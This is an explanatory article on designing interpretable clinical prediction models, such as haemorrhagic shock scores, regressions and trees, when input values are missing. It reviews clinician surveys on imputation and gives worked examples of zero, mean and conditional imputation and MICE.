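# Designing interpretable clinical prediction models around how clinicians reason with observed features

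## Prediction models at the bedside and the values they lack

A trauma team has minutes to judge whether an injured patient is in haemorrhagic shock, in which blood loss leaves the organs without enough oxygen. Haemorrhagic shock kills nearly 1.5 million people a year worldwide, according to *Early Prediction of Massive Transfusion for Patients With Traumatic Hemorrhage* (2023). Patients die if the team calls for large amounts of blood too late, but calling for it too readily wastes a scarce supply. The team would like to know the patient's haemoglobin, the concentration of oxygen-carrying protein in the blood, but the result is often not back yet.

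Min, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Validation of a Simplified Five-Variable Score for Predicting Massive Transfusion*, found that patients at a Korean trauma centre who went on to need massive transfusion received their first blood a median of 17 minutes after arrival. A machine in the resuscitation room returned lactate and calcium within two minutes, but haemoglobin came from a separate sample. Other hospitals can measure haemoglobin at the bedside but wait for standard clotting results, which often take at least 30 to 45 minutes, according to *The “Coagulation Box” and a New Hemoglobin-Driven Algorithm for Bleeding Control* (2013). An early haemoglobin can also mislead, because the concentration drops only once fluid dilutes the remaining blood, but the patient keeps bleeding while clinicians wait for a more informative value. Figueiredo, Taconet and colleagues (2018),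 in *How useful are hemoglobin concentration and its variations to predict significant hemorrhage*, studied 6,402 French trauma patients and found that those with significant bleeding had a median haemoglobin of 12.5 g/dl at the scene and 9.6 g/dl on reaching hospital.

A clinical prediction model is a formula or set of rules, usually fitted to the records of past patients, that turns facts about a new patient into an estimated risk. Mi, Tendulkar and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Missing Data Imputation and Internal Validation in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, divide such models into diagnostic ones, which estimate whether a patient has a condition now, and prognostic ones, which estimate whether something will happen later. The inputs, such as blood pressure, age and haemoglobin, are called features. A feature is "observed" if someone measured it for this patient. Most models are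 designed for patients whose features have all been observed, but clinicians such as a trauma team have to make decisions even when some values are missing.

### Three ways to turn features into a risk

The simplest model is a points score, which a clinician adds up to read off the risk. Min and colleagues give one point each for a systolic blood pressure of 110 mmHg or less, a lactate of at least 4.0 mmol/L, an ionised calcium of 1.05 mmol/L or less, a pelvic fracture, and an ultrasound scan that is positive for internal bleeding. Of their patients with no points, 2.8% needed massive transfusion, compared with 13.0% of those with one point, 24.4% with two, 55.4% with three and 82.9% with four. The figure for five points was 81.2%, but only 32 patients scored five.

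Logistic regression gives each feature its own weight. Hamada, Rosa and colleagues (2018), in *Development and validation of a pre-hospital “Red Flag” alert*, fitted one to predict severe haemorrhage from what an ambulance team knows. The sum z starts at −3.33. It then goes up by:

- 1.32 if the shock index (heart rate divided by systolic pressure) is at least 1
- 1.32 if the pelvis is unstable
- 0.98 if the team has put in a breathing tube
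- 0.92 if haemoglobin is 13 g/dl or less
- 0.87 if mean blood pressure is 70 mmHg or less
- 0.59 if oxygen saturation is 90% or less
- 0.42 if the patient is over 50

The risk is 1 / (1 + e^−z). A patient with a heart rate of 120, a systolic pressure of 110 and none of the other signs has a z of −2.01 and a risk of 12%. If the haemoglobin turns out to be 12 g/dl, z rises to −1.09 and the risk to 25%.

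Hamada and colleagues then simplified the regression into an alert that goes off when any two of the first five signs are present. Without a haemoglobin result, the patient above has one sign. A low result would add a second, so whether the hospital prepares for a major bleed depends on the missing value. If the patient's mean pressure had also fallen to 70, the alert would go off whatever the haemoglobin, although the risk from the regression would still be either 24% or 45%, depending on the result. How much a missing value matters therefore depends on the patient and on the form of the model.

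A decision tree sorts patients by one test after another, instead of adding up points, until each lands in a group with a known risk. The ADHERE tree, for people in hospital with acute heart failure, checks blood urea nitrogen against 43 mg/dl, then systolic pressure against 115 mmHg, then creatinine against 2.75 mg/dl. *Prediction models and risk scores in different types of heart failure* (2025) reports that the risk of dying in hospital ranges from 2.1% to 21.9% across the resulting groups. A patient with no blood urea nitrogen result cannot get past the first split. In trees generally, though, a missing value does no harm if it is used only on branches the patient doesn't reach.

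Stempfle, James and colleagues (2024), in *Handling missing values in clinical machine learning*, showed all three forms to French trauma clinicians in a survey about haemorrhagic shock. None of the three can handle a missing value unaided, because the regression lacks one term of its sum, the score has a rule that may or may not apply, and the tree has a split with no indication of which branch to follow.

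Researchers usually grade such models by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In the data of Figueiredo and colleagues, haemoglobin alone had an AUROC of 0.72 at the scene and about 0.9 at the hospital. When Hamada and colleagues simplified their regression into an alert, the AUROC fell only from 0.84 to 0.83. But AUROC measures only ranking, so halving every risk a model predicts would leave its AUROC unchanged and mislead anyone who took the percentages at face value.

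### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

The score, the regression and the tree are all interpretable models, meaning that a person can follow the whole calculation. The alternative is to train a model too complicated to follow, such as a neural network or a combination of hundreds of trees, and then use a separate method to produce a post-hoc explanation of its output. A common post-hoc explanation is a SHAP chart, which shows how much each feature contributed to a prediction.

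The tradition of designing interpretable models owes much to the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argued for using them in high-stakes decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, a preprint of an article that appeared in 2019, Rudin (2018) argues that an explanation that matched the black box completely would make the black box unnecessary. Any less faithful explanation is wrong for some patients. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong one time in ten, and the user cannot tell when. Even an explanation that reproduces every prediction may use different features than the model does.

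Rudin also argues that people who make serious decisions have to combine a model's output with information that is not in the database. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate the chance of re-arrest. It leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, which some judges may not know. A judge who could read the formula would see the omission and could allow for it. By the same reasoning, a doctor using a points score can see that haemoglobin has added nothing because it has not been measured, and can work out how many points a low result would add.

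Rudin calls it a myth that models must be less accurate to be readable, at least for tabular data with meaningful features. When a team including Rudin predicted failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the results helped the team find errors in the data, which improved performance far more. There is also a theoretical reason to expect accurate simple models. Finite data often allow many models of nearly equal accuracy, and a larger set of such models is more likely to include a simple one. Finding a simple one is hard, and RiskSLIM, an algorithm from Rudin's group, does it by searching for whole-number points between −10 and 10 for each feature that minimise the average prediction error plus a fixed penalty for every feature the score uses.

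Not everyone gives interpretability priority. Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021), in *Machine learning in medicine*, report Alex John London's view that doctors' own reasoning is less explicable than people suppose and that repeated proof that a model works should come first. Yoon and colleagues answer with a well-known image classifier whose accuracy figures looked fine even though it told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

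A trauma study appears to contradict Rudin on accuracy. In *Intelligent prediction of RBC demand in trauma patients using decision tree methods*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2021) compared a logistic regression, a single decision tree and XGBoost, which combines many trees, for predicting transfusion. Without blood tests, their AUROCs were close, at 0.72, 0.69 and 0.71 respectively. With blood tests, XGBoost reached 0.94, against 0.80 for the regression and 0.82 for the tree. But where a patient had several results, Feng and colleagues used the one closest to the transfusion, whether it came before or after, so some inputs may not have existed when a doctor had to decide. Other machine-learning models for haemorrhage have also passed 0.9, but most were not tested on outside patients, according to *Artificial intelligence in trauma care* (2026). It remains unclear whether more complex models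 are more accurate in the first minutes, when few results are available.

### Why values are missing

A value may be missing because the result is still pending or because nobody ordered the test. The decision not to order a test carries information about the missing value. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2022) gives two examples. If a doctor sees no fever and does not order a test for C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, the missing value is probably normal. But when a doctor sees an obvious case of shingles and does not order a test for antibodies to the virus, the result would probably have been abnormal.

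Sometimes a value is missing because there is no time to measure it or the patient is too ill. Sometimes it has been recorded, but the model has no access to it. *Challenges in detecting and predicting adverse drug events via distributed analysis* (2025) lists laboratory systems with no link to the research database among the possible causes of gaps in data from German university hospitals. Doctors also lack information, even outside emergencies. *Missing Clinical Information in NHS hospital outpatient clinics* (2011) reports that doctors lacked key information for 15% of 1,161 patients and made a decision without it in a fifth of those cases.

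Statisticians sort gaps by what the chance of a gap depends on, following a scheme that Donald Rubin published in 1976.

| Kind of missingness | The chance that a value is missing depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completely at random | Nothing about the patient, recorded or not | Someone drops a rack of blood tubes |
| At random | Only values that are on record | Doctors skip C-reactive protein when the recorded temperature is normal |
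| Not at random | The missing value itself, or something else that nobody recorded | A patient's blood pressure is too low for the cuff to read |

The name "missing at random" is misleading, because these gaps can follow a strict rule, as in the temperature example, so long as the record contains everything the rule uses. *What is the difference between missing completely at random* notes that researchers often confuse it with "missing completely at random" and wrongly give up on standard methods. Gaps that are completely at random are uncommon in sick people. In dialysis trials, patients leave questionnaires blank because they are in hospital or feel too unwell, so *Methods for Addressing Missing Patient-Reported Outcome Data in Longitudinal Clinical Trials* (2026) considers "missing completely at random" rarely plausible there. Telling the other two categories apart requires someone who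 knows how the ward works. *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* points out that observational data alone cannot distinguish them, because the evidence needed to do so is missing.

In the Korean trauma data, none of the 28 patients with missing lactate values needed massive transfusion. Blood pressure, by contrast, was missing for 13.4% of patients who needed massive transfusion and only 1.9% of the rest. Both are examples of informative missingness, in which the absence of a measurement is related to the outcome. Including this information in a model can improve its predictions. In *Preserving Informative Presence* (2025), adding only whether doctors had ordered laboratory tests, without the results, raised the AUROC of a model with five vital signs and age from 0.831 to 0.849.

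### Training time and prediction time

Values can be missing both at training time, when researchers fit a model to old records, and at prediction time, when clinicians use it on a real patient. The simplest remedy in research is to exclude patients with incomplete records. Min and colleagues excluded 70 people with no recorded blood pressure, 49 of whom had needed massive transfusion, and acknowledge that this may have biased their sample towards survivors. Clinicians in the resuscitation room cannot exclude patients like these 49, who are among those who most need a decision.

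Training data can also be more complete than the information available at the bedside. All 1,462 patients in the Korean study had a haemoglobin value, because records compiled afterwards include every result that eventually arrived. The team may not have had that result when it called for blood, but a model trained on these records will require it for every patient.

When a value is missing, many models return no prediction. *Avaliação da Acurácia do Escore ADHERE em uma Coorte Brasileira* (2025) reports that researchers could calculate the ADHERE risk for only 266 of 304 patients in a Brazilian hospital cohort. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* (2018) describes software that calculated the risk of nausea after surgery during the operation itself, when the doctor could not ask for an answer missing from the record because the patient was already under anaesthesia. Sun, McCoy and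 colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the implementation challenge of risk prediction model*, list missing information at the time of calculation as one reason clinicians underuse prediction models. Software can estimate the missing value, but some of the methods that work well in research use the patient's outcome, which is unknown at prediction time.

The trauma team has a blood pressure, a heart rate and a scan, but no haemoglobin result. What should a model do, and what should it show, when some values are missing?

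## What clinicians do when a value is missing

One way to decide how a model should handle a missing value is to ask the clinicians who would use it. In July and August 2024, Stempfle and colleagues emailed a survey to 214 clinicians at 29 French trauma centres in TraumaBase, a network that holds data on more than 50,000 trauma cases. Fifty-five people responded, but only 20 of them finished. Most respondents were doctors in anaesthesia or intensive care, and their average age was 41. A preprint of the study, *Expert Study on Interpretable Machine Learning Models with Missing Data*, mentions 71 clinicians in its abstract, but its results cover 55.

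The 41 questions covered the respondents' backgrounds and attitudes to AI, how they diagnose haemorrhagic shock now, how they would handle a patient with a missing value, and what they would want from a future model. Because some respondents dropped out, the number of answers varies considerably between questions, and only 12 people described what a future model would need.

### Habits at the bedside

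When a score is missing a value, many respondents fill in a plausible one based on the patient's history and the rest of the clinical picture. Some assume the worst to avoid underestimating the risk, though one pointed out that this wastes resources. Others add up only the items they have, or abandon the score if an important item is missing, because an invented value could "skew the score concept". One respondent would look for a substitute test, such as thromboelastography (which tracks a blood sample as it clots) when the prothrombin time (a standard laboratory clotting test) is unavailable.

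These habits can give the same patient very different risks, and only the substitute test adds a new measurement. In the earlier example from the regression by Hamada and colleagues, the risk is 12% if the doctor leaves haemoglobin out and 25% if the doctor assumes that it is low. Leaving it out gives the same risk as entering a haemoglobin above 13 g/dl, so the doctor has in effect assumed a reassuring result. A doctor who enters a plausible value will get one of these two figures, depending on how pale and how badly hurt the patient looks.

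Imputation means filling in a missing value with an estimate so that a model can run. Stempfle and colleagues call it implicit when clinicians estimate the value themselves from the other findings and their experience, and explicit when software applies a fixed rule, such as using the average value among past patients.

### One patient and three models

In the central part of the survey, respondents saw a patient with one missing value next to a risk score, a logistic regression and a decision tree, all of similar accuracy. They had to predict haemorrhagic shock, which for this purpose meant any of the following:

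- at least one unit of red cells in the resuscitation room
- at least four units within six hours
- a procedure to stop the bleeding within six hours
- death from haemorrhagic shock within 24 hours

In the published illustration, the missing value is the maximum heart rate, which can add two points to the score. A patient with two points from other signs has a predicted 32% risk of shock, and two more points for heart rate would raise that risk to 88%. The follow-up questions are about haemoglobin instead, so it is unclear which missing value respondents had in mind when they answered.

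About half of the 20 people who answered were confident that they could explain the score and the tree with a value missing, and they interpreted the results correctly. They were less confident about the regression, which only six people interpreted correctly, probably because adding points to a total is easy, whereas working out how a missing term changes 1 / (1 + e^−z) takes a calculator. The 23 respondents who answered the questions on trust also trusted the score and the tree more than the regression. Stempfle (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Prediction with Missing Values at Test Time*, attributes this scepticism to a perception that linear models handle missing values badly.

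Stempfle and colleagues also told respondents that the average haemoglobin of women in the data was 12.70 g/dl, and asked whether this changed their prediction. Most considered the average irrelevant. One wrote, "I don't see the relevance of giving an average value," and pointed out that each patient is unique. Some feared that an average would make a bleeding patient look safer than she was.

Whether it would do so depends on the model. In the regression by Hamada and colleagues, 12.70 counts as low, so it would take the patient in that example to 25%, as the worst-case assumption does. In a model with a cut-off of 11 g/dl, the average would add nothing. Either way, the average reflects nothing about this patient except her sex, which was the respondents' main objection.

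Another question was about a score that had predicted shock after counting the missing value as zero. Many respondents would ignore the missing feature. That is reasonable if every item can only add points, because the prediction will stay positive whatever the missing result turns out to be. Some wanted the screen to mark the zero clearly and show how uncertain it was.

For the tree, respondents considered a surrogate split, in which a different feature decides which branch the patient takes. Fewer of them knew this method, and it caused some confusion. Many thought it could be useful as long as the screen showed where the substitution happened.

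### Whether clinicians prefer models that need no imputation

Stempfle and colleagues conclude that clinicians prefer native handling, in which a model predicts from incomplete inputs without first filling in the missing values, but the clinicians' answers support a narrower conclusion.

The approach that best matched the respondents' own reasoning was implicit imputation, in which the doctor estimates the missing value. The questionnaire defines it as filling in a value "by considering the values of the other features", which also describes MICE (multivariate imputation by chained equations), a statistical method that predicts each missing value from the others. But doctors know how they reached their own estimates and can use signs that no database contains. Respondents may therefore object more to estimates that they cannot check, or that ignore the patient, than to imputation itself.

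The patient case hardly tested native handling of missing values. The only native method in the published questions about the patient was the surrogate split, which confused people. None of the questions involved XGBoost, which Stempfle and colleagues give as their example of a native method, but its many combined trees are too complicated for a clinician to follow.

Respondents also marked their three favourite ways of handling missing values, so the results are counts of favourites rather than a true ranking. Mean imputation was among the most popular choices, although most respondents had dismissed the average haemoglobin. Surrogate splits also did well, despite the confusion. Respondents may have chosen names they recognised, or they may consider an average acceptable as a general method but useless for the patient in front of them. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

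The question discouraged respondents from choosing MICE by introducing it as an example of "so-called black box models" that use "complex, often non-transparent algorithms". Stempfle and colleagues report that respondents chose such methods in less than 10% of cases, though the count they give, 6 of 51, is nearly 12%. They suggest that doctors may also avoid MICE because few learn about it in training. One respondent asked for a screen offering a choice of several imputed values, with their uncertainty. MICE normally produces several values for each missing one, so it already provides part of what this respondent wanted.

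Opinions also differed between groups. Stempfle and colleagues used factor analysis, a technique for finding people with similar patterns of answers, to sort the respondents into four clusters.

| Respondents | Experience and attitudes | Preferred ways to handle a missing value |
|---|---|---|
| 14 (25%) | Use AI daily and know all three models well | Implicit imputation, ahead of MICE and surrogate splits |
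| 12 (22%) | Fear AI and job losses, trust AI's capabilities blindly, but rate current products poorly | Zero imputation or surrogate splits |
| 9 (16%) | Seldom use risk scores, and dislike all three models when a value is missing | Implicit imputation and surrogate splits, though comfortable with MICE |
| 20 (36%) | Left much of their background information blank | None reported |

The clearest support for implicit imputation over the alternatives comes from 14 people who already use AI every day. Stempfle describes them as the largest group, which is true only if one excludes the 20 with missing information, as the survey's own analysis suggests doing. To form the groups, the researchers had to fill in unanswered questions, and for multiple-choice questions they used the most common answer. This is similar to how the respondents did not want missing patient data to be handled.

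About three-quarters of the people invited to the survey did not reply, and those who did may be unusually interested in prediction models or unusually worried about them. Nobody used a model on a real patient, so the survey measures stated preference and trust, not actual use or changes in decisions.

### How accurate a clinician's own estimate is

Doctors may prefer to estimate a missing value themselves, and Chen, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Physician Gestalt for Anemia Detection in the Emergency Department*, tested how well they do this for haemoglobin. Gestalt is a clinician's overall judgement of a patient, formed without a formal score. Five emergency physicians in Taiwan guessed the haemoglobin of 100 patients from only their age, sex and photographs of their inner eyelids. The correlation between the guesses and the laboratory results was only 0.31 to 0.41, where 1 is perfect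 agreement in rank. The physicians were better at judging who was anaemic, with AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.78.

Guesses by physicians of the same seniority agreed with each other much more than with the laboratory results. The correlation between the physicians' guesses was 0.71 for the junior pair and 0.67 for the mid-level pair. Chen and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have been making the same mistakes. If so, asking a colleague for a second opinion could make a doctor more confident without making the estimate more accurate.

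In *Smartphone app for non-invasive detection of anemia using only patient-sourced photos*, haematologists were no more reliable when they estimated haemoglobin from photographs of 50 patients' fingernails. Their estimates were within 4.6 g/dl of the measured value 95% of the time, so an estimate of 12 g/dl could mean a true value anywhere from about 7 to nearly 17, which includes both severe anaemia and a healthy result.

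Photographs leave out much of what a trauma team can see and feel, such as a weak pulse or clothes soaked in blood. The patients in Taiwan were also mostly stable. Only 7% came by ambulance, and only two had a haemoglobin below 7 g/dl. These studies show that pallor is a poor guide to haemoglobin, but not how well a trauma doctor would estimate it with the whole patient in view. The ShockMatrix studies, from the same network as the French survey, come closer to real practice. They compare doctors' predictions of shock with a model's, though predicting shock is different from estimating a missing value.

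Implicit imputation also creates a statistical problem. In *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods*, Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) simulated changes in how gaps are filled between the stages of a model's development and use. They found that if users can leave values out, developers need to use the same imputation method when they build and test the model. Developers can hardly do this with implicit imputation, because two doctors may fill the same gap differently and old records seldom show what a doctor would have guessed. The accuracy measured in testing may therefore not hold in clinical use.

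### Showing clinicians an estimate

The French respondents reacted mainly to descriptions of methods. Haitjema, Nijman and colleagues (2024), in *The use of imputation in clinical decision support systems*, showed clinicians at University Medical Center Utrecht actual estimates on a screen. They recruited 17 clinicians, mostly from cardiology and related fields, and 13 finished the study. The clinicians used a modified version of U-Prevent, a decision support system (software that gives patient-specific predictions or advice). It calculated the SMART score, the ten-year risk of another cardiovascular event in someone who already has vascular disease.

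The imputation method was built for use during a consultation. The software stores each feature's average among past patients and how strongly the features vary together. For a new patient, it uses the recorded values to estimate the most likely value of each missing one. The screen shows that estimate with a 95% confidence interval. For yes-or-no features such as diabetes, the interval appears as a range of probabilities.

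Each clinician worked through three written cases based on real patients, always in the same order. All three had a predicted risk of around 15%, the usual threshold for treatment with this score, so a small error could have changed the recommendation. The clinicians answered questions before the software filled in the missing values, after it did, and again once they had seen the true values.

The clinicians guessed the missing values before seeing any imputed ones, and their guesses were generally quite close to the true values. These guesses were much more accurate than the ones from photographs in Taiwan, but the tasks were different. The Utrecht clinicians had a written case with many known values, and they were estimating quantities such as cholesterol and blood pressure in patients who were not bleeding.

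They also found most of the software's estimates realistic. All of them accepted the C-reactive protein estimate in the first case, and 93% accepted the cholesterol estimates in the second. The main exception was the estimated number of years since the patient's first cardiovascular event, which only 47% found realistic. Their answers about the resulting risk were less favourable.

| Missing values | Comfortable predicting risk with imputed values | Found the difference from the true risk acceptable | Comfortable after seeing the true values | Would use imputation to choose treatment |
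|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systolic pressure, C-reactive protein | 67% | 80% | 60% | 18% |
| C-reactive protein, three cholesterol values, years since first event | 29% | 23% | 23% | 8% |
| Systolic pressure, diabetes, use of anti-clotting drugs | 15% | 92% | 54% | 15% |

With so few participants, one person changes a figure by six to eight percentage points, and the article gives comfort in the third case as 18% in its text but 15% in its table. Even so, hardly anyone was comfortable with the prediction in that case, yet nearly everyone found its error acceptable once they knew the true values. Haitjema and colleagues suggest that people expected the method to do badly. The percentages shown for diabetes and medication, which several clinicians found hard to interpret, may have made this worse. Doctors can find out whether someone has diabetes by asking, so they may see a predicted probability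 as a poor substitute.

Showing the confidence intervals made the clinicians less comfortable in the first two cases. In the third, their comfort was already very low. They complained that the intervals were too wide to support a decision, and some intervals included impossible negative values. The negative values probably come from the method's assumption that features follow a normal distribution, which has no lower limit. Better modelling could remove them but might not make the intervals much narrower, because the missing value may be hard to predict from the others.

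The intervals also described the missing value, not the risk, so they didn't show doctors whether the risk could cross the treatment threshold. A small uncertainty about cholesterol might change the risk much more than a larger one about C-reactive protein. This fits the clinicians' own priorities in the second case, where 93% wanted to measure cholesterol and only 13% wanted to measure C-reactive protein. *A computerised decision support system for cardiovascular risk management* describes an earlier dashboard at the same hospital that already filled in missing C-reactive protein with the average. Most French respondents dismissed this crude method for haemoglobin, but the dashboard applied it to a feature that few Utrecht clinicians cared about.

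Between 77% and 87% of the participants would use the imputation method for similar patients. They preferred to use it for learning, informing the patient and deciding which further tests to order. Few would use it to choose a treatment. Haitjema and colleagues conclude that imputation has to become more accurate before clinicians will be comfortable using it in routine care. The third case suggests that accuracy alone would not be enough, since the clinicians remained divided even after learning that the error was small.

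### What the two studies have in common

The French and Dutch clinicians faced different decisions. A trauma team may have to act within minutes, but a cardiologist estimating ten-year risk can usually wait for a cholesterol result, so the Dutch clinicians' preference for measuring almost everything is unsurprising. Their reluctance to treat patients based on imputed values may not apply in emergencies, where waiting is also risky.

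Both groups distinguished between an estimate that seems reasonable and one they would act on. The French respondents wanted estimates to take account of the individual patient. The Utrecht software did this, and most clinicians found the values realistic, but they still didn't want to base treatment on them.

Some French respondents asked to see the uncertainty in a prediction, but the Dutch clinicians became less comfortable when they saw it. Lower comfort is not a failure if the prediction really is uncertain. Neither study measured whether clinicians make better decisions when they see the uncertainty, which is the important question. Haitjema and colleagues state that they did not design their survey to test the effect on decision-making.

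Few later studies have asked clinicians about missing inputs. In *Beyond Predictions*, a University of Pittsburgh dissertation, Edakalavan (2025) built models to predict blood clots after surgery, replaced each missing value with a range of plausible ones, and recorded how far the predicted risk moved. This shows which missing result matters for a given patient. Clinicians then reviewed cases with and without explanations and uncertainty estimates, to measure changes in their perception of risk, their confidence and their decisions. This design can show an effect that a survey of preferences cannot, although the clinicians were reviewing cases rather than providing live care.

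*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) reports on clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics who used a system called AICare. One clinician began to doubt the imputed values because the system made them visible. A resident said the AI had "observational blind spots", such as swelling or a subtle change in a patient's mental state. Trust also fell when the system's text mentioned digestive disease although the patient's recorded value for it was zero. Marking estimates clearly may therefore reduce trust in a tool, which is appropriate when the estimates are poor.

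No one appears to have repeated the French survey elsewhere, though Stempfle calls for studies in other countries, where clinicians keep records differently.

### Requirements for models and screens

The clinicians' comments and answers lead to eight requirements. Almost all the evidence concerns what clinicians say they want.

1. Rest the prediction on values measured for this patient wherever possible. Most of the Utrecht clinicians wanted to measure the missing values other than C-reactive protein, and at most 18% would choose treatment with imputed ones. The French preference for native handling points the same way, but it is weaker evidence, because respondents also liked implicit imputation and often chose mean imputation.

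2. If an estimate is unavoidable, fit it to the individual patient. Most French respondents dismissed an average haemoglobin, and most Utrecht clinicians found individual estimates realistic. The popularity of mean imputation among the French favourites counts against this requirement.

3. Mark every estimated or substituted value, and state where it came from. French respondents asked for this when they considered zeros and surrogate splits, and four of the 12 who described their needs wanted clear guidelines and transparency about missing data. The AICare study suggests that marking estimates can lower trust.

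4. Show the uncertainty in a form that helps with the decision. Some French respondents asked to see uncertainty. The Utrecht clinicians found wide intervals and probabilities for yes-or-no features hard to use. A range for the risk itself, as in Edakalavan's work, would address the decision more directly, but neither survey tested one.

5. Leave room for the clinician's own judgement, including findings that the model does not have. Implicit imputation was the closest match to how the French respondents already work, and one of them wrote "CLINICAL EXAMINATION OF THE PATIENT!" in capitals. The resident who used AICare made a similar point. The photograph studies are a warning that a clinician's estimate of a particular value can be far off.

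6. Keep the calculation easy to follow when a value is missing. About half of the 20 French respondents were confident with the score and the tree, whereas only six read the regression correctly. Two of the 12 who described their needs wanted conclusions that non-technical users could understand.

7. Test the model on outside patients, and show users how imputation affects its results. The same two respondents recommended external validation and visual aids. The simulations by Tsvetanova and colleagues add a technical reason to test a model with the same handling of missing values that its users will rely on.

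8. Take account of the patient's history and of the order in which information arrives. Several French respondents mentioned this. It has the thinnest support of the eight, since none of the three models in the survey used a patient's history and nobody compared one that did.

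## What a model does with a missing value

An invented model of haemorrhagic shock shows how much can depend on one missing number. It calculates the log-odds of shock, which is the z in the earlier regression, by adding four terms:

log-odds = −3 + 1.5 (if systolic pressure is under 100) + 1.2 (if heart rate is over 110) + 0.5 × (13 − haemoglobin)

A patient arrives with a systolic pressure of 85 mmHg, a heart rate of 120 and no haemoglobin result. The first three terms sum to −0.3, and the rest of the total depends on what the model uses in place of the missing result.

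| Haemoglobin entered | Log-odds | Risk of shock |
|---|---|---|
| 14 g/dl, if that is the true value | −0.8 | 31% |
| 12.7 g/dl, the average among past patients | −0.15 | 46% |
| 8 g/dl, if that is the true value | 2.2 | 90% |
| 0, because the software stores a blank as zero | 6.2 | 99.8% |

### Zeros, averages and blanks

Nobody could survive with a haemoglobin of zero, and a risk of 99.8% is extreme enough that a doctor might suspect an error. Other zeros are harder to notice. Developers often standardise a feature before fitting a model by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation (a measure of how widely the values spread). If the standard deviation is 2 g/dl, the invented formula becomes −2.85 + 1.5 + 1.2 − 1.0 × standardised haemoglobin. Zero now means the average haemoglobin, 12.7 g/dl, and gives a risk of 46%. A clinician who reads on the screen that the software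 has "set the missing value to zero" therefore learns very little without knowing the scale.

Filling in a missing value with the average is easy to describe, and a clinician can see the number. But this patient's low blood pressure and fast pulse both suggest bleeding, so the average of 12.7 is probably too high.

A points score that adds no points for a missing value treats "not measured" as "normal", as did the doctors who added up only the items they had. If the score gives three points for low blood pressure, two for a fast pulse and two for a haemoglobin under 11, this patient, whose haemoglobin wasn't measured, gets five. The screen could show "five, or seven if haemoglobin is low".

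A decision tree might split first on blood pressure, then on heart rate for patients whose pressure is under 100 and on haemoglobin for patients with normal pressure. If a patient's pressure is under 100, the tree can make a prediction even when their haemoglobin is missing. Some developers train models so that predictions need missing values less often.

### What filled-in values do to a model

Zeros and averages also affect what a model learns from old records. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, examined this with explainable boosting machines, a kind of interpretable or "glass-box" model that adds up one curve per feature:

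log-odds = constant + f₁(feature 1) + f₂(feature 2) + …

Each curve shows how much each value of its feature raises or lowers the risk. The algorithm builds the curves from many small trees, so they can jump where the data do.

In a set of pneumonia records, 91% of patients had no recorded heart rate, and the missing values were stored as zero. No patient had a recorded rate between 38 and 125, which suggests that staff wrote down only abnormal ones. Heart rate contributed least to the model's risk score, −0.04, when its value was zero. The model added 0.22 for rates between 38 and 125, where it had no patients to learn from. It would therefore have rated a new patient with a measured heart rate of 80 as sicker than one with no measurement. Earlier users of the data had not noticed the problem. Because the model was a set of curves, Chen and colleagues could correct it by lowering the heart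 rate curve between 38 and 125 by hand.

They could not repair the second example this way. It concerned the P/F ratio, a measure of how well the lungs pass oxygen into the blood, in intensive care records. The ratio was missing for 60% of patients, and filling the gaps with the average of 323.6 produced a sharp dip in risk at that value. Doctors tend to skip the test when a patient seems well oxygenated, so the dip came from healthy, untested patients. The model would give the same low risk to someone with a measured ratio of 323, whose lungs are impaired. Editing the curve cannot separate the two groups because they share one value.

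The dip hardly affected the model's overall accuracy, because it gave the right answer for the 60%. A developer who looked only at AUROC would probably have missed the dip. Chen and colleagues wrote a program to look for such spikes at the average, and it flagged four of 13 continuous features in the same records.

More sophisticated imputation did not solve the problem. Chen and colleagues tried a random forest, which combines many trees to predict each missing value, and a nearest-neighbour method, which averages the most similar patients. Both filled in ratios that were too low for healthy people, and so reduced the predicted risk for a wider range of sick patients than filling in the average had. This conclusion depends on the clinical assumption that the untested patients were healthy, because their true ratios are unknown.

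### Estimating the value from the patient's other findings

The Utrecht software that Haitjema and colleagues tested uses real-time imputation. This method needs only stored summaries, so a hospital can use it without access to past patients' raw records. The calculation is short when only one feature is known. Suppose systolic pressure averages 125 mmHg with a standard deviation of 25, and its correlation with haemoglobin is 0.4 (these figures are invented too).

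1. The patient's pressure of 85 is 40 below average, which is 1.6 standard deviations.
2. Multiplying by the correlation puts the expected haemoglobin 0.64 standard deviations below its own average. That is 1.3 g/dl lower, or 11.4.
3. The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of 2 × √(1 − 0.4²), or 1.8 g/dl, so the 95% interval runs from 7.8 to 15.0.
4. The risk is 62% at the estimate, and anywhere from 21% to 91% across the interval.

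The estimate suits this patient better than the average does, but its interval is still very wide, since a correlation of 0.4 narrows the uncertainty by only 8%.

In this calculation, the estimated haemoglobin falls by 0.032 g/dl for every mmHg of blood pressure below 125, which adds 0.016 to the log-odds. Imputation adds no new information about the patient and only increases the weight of blood pressure in the model when haemoglobin is missing. A screen could explain it that way without displaying a haemoglobin value that nobody measured.

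MICE, the method that few French respondents chose, handles gaps in several features at once. Mühlemann, Stange and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing imputation approaches to handle systematically missing inputs in risk calculators*, describe the steps:

1. Fill each gap with a random draw from the observed values of that feature.
2. Choose one feature, fit a regression that predicts it from the others, and replace its filled-in values with random draws from that regression's predictions.
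3. Do the same for every other feature with gaps, and keep cycling until the results settle.
4. Repeat the whole procedure to get several completed versions of the data.

The draws are random so that they keep the uncertainty that a single best guess would hide. If the patient's haemoglobin is 8, 10 and 12 in three versions, the invented model gives risks of 90%, 77% and 55%. Software can report the average, 74%, or show all three. A clinician can easily read the range but would struggle to trace where any of the values came from.

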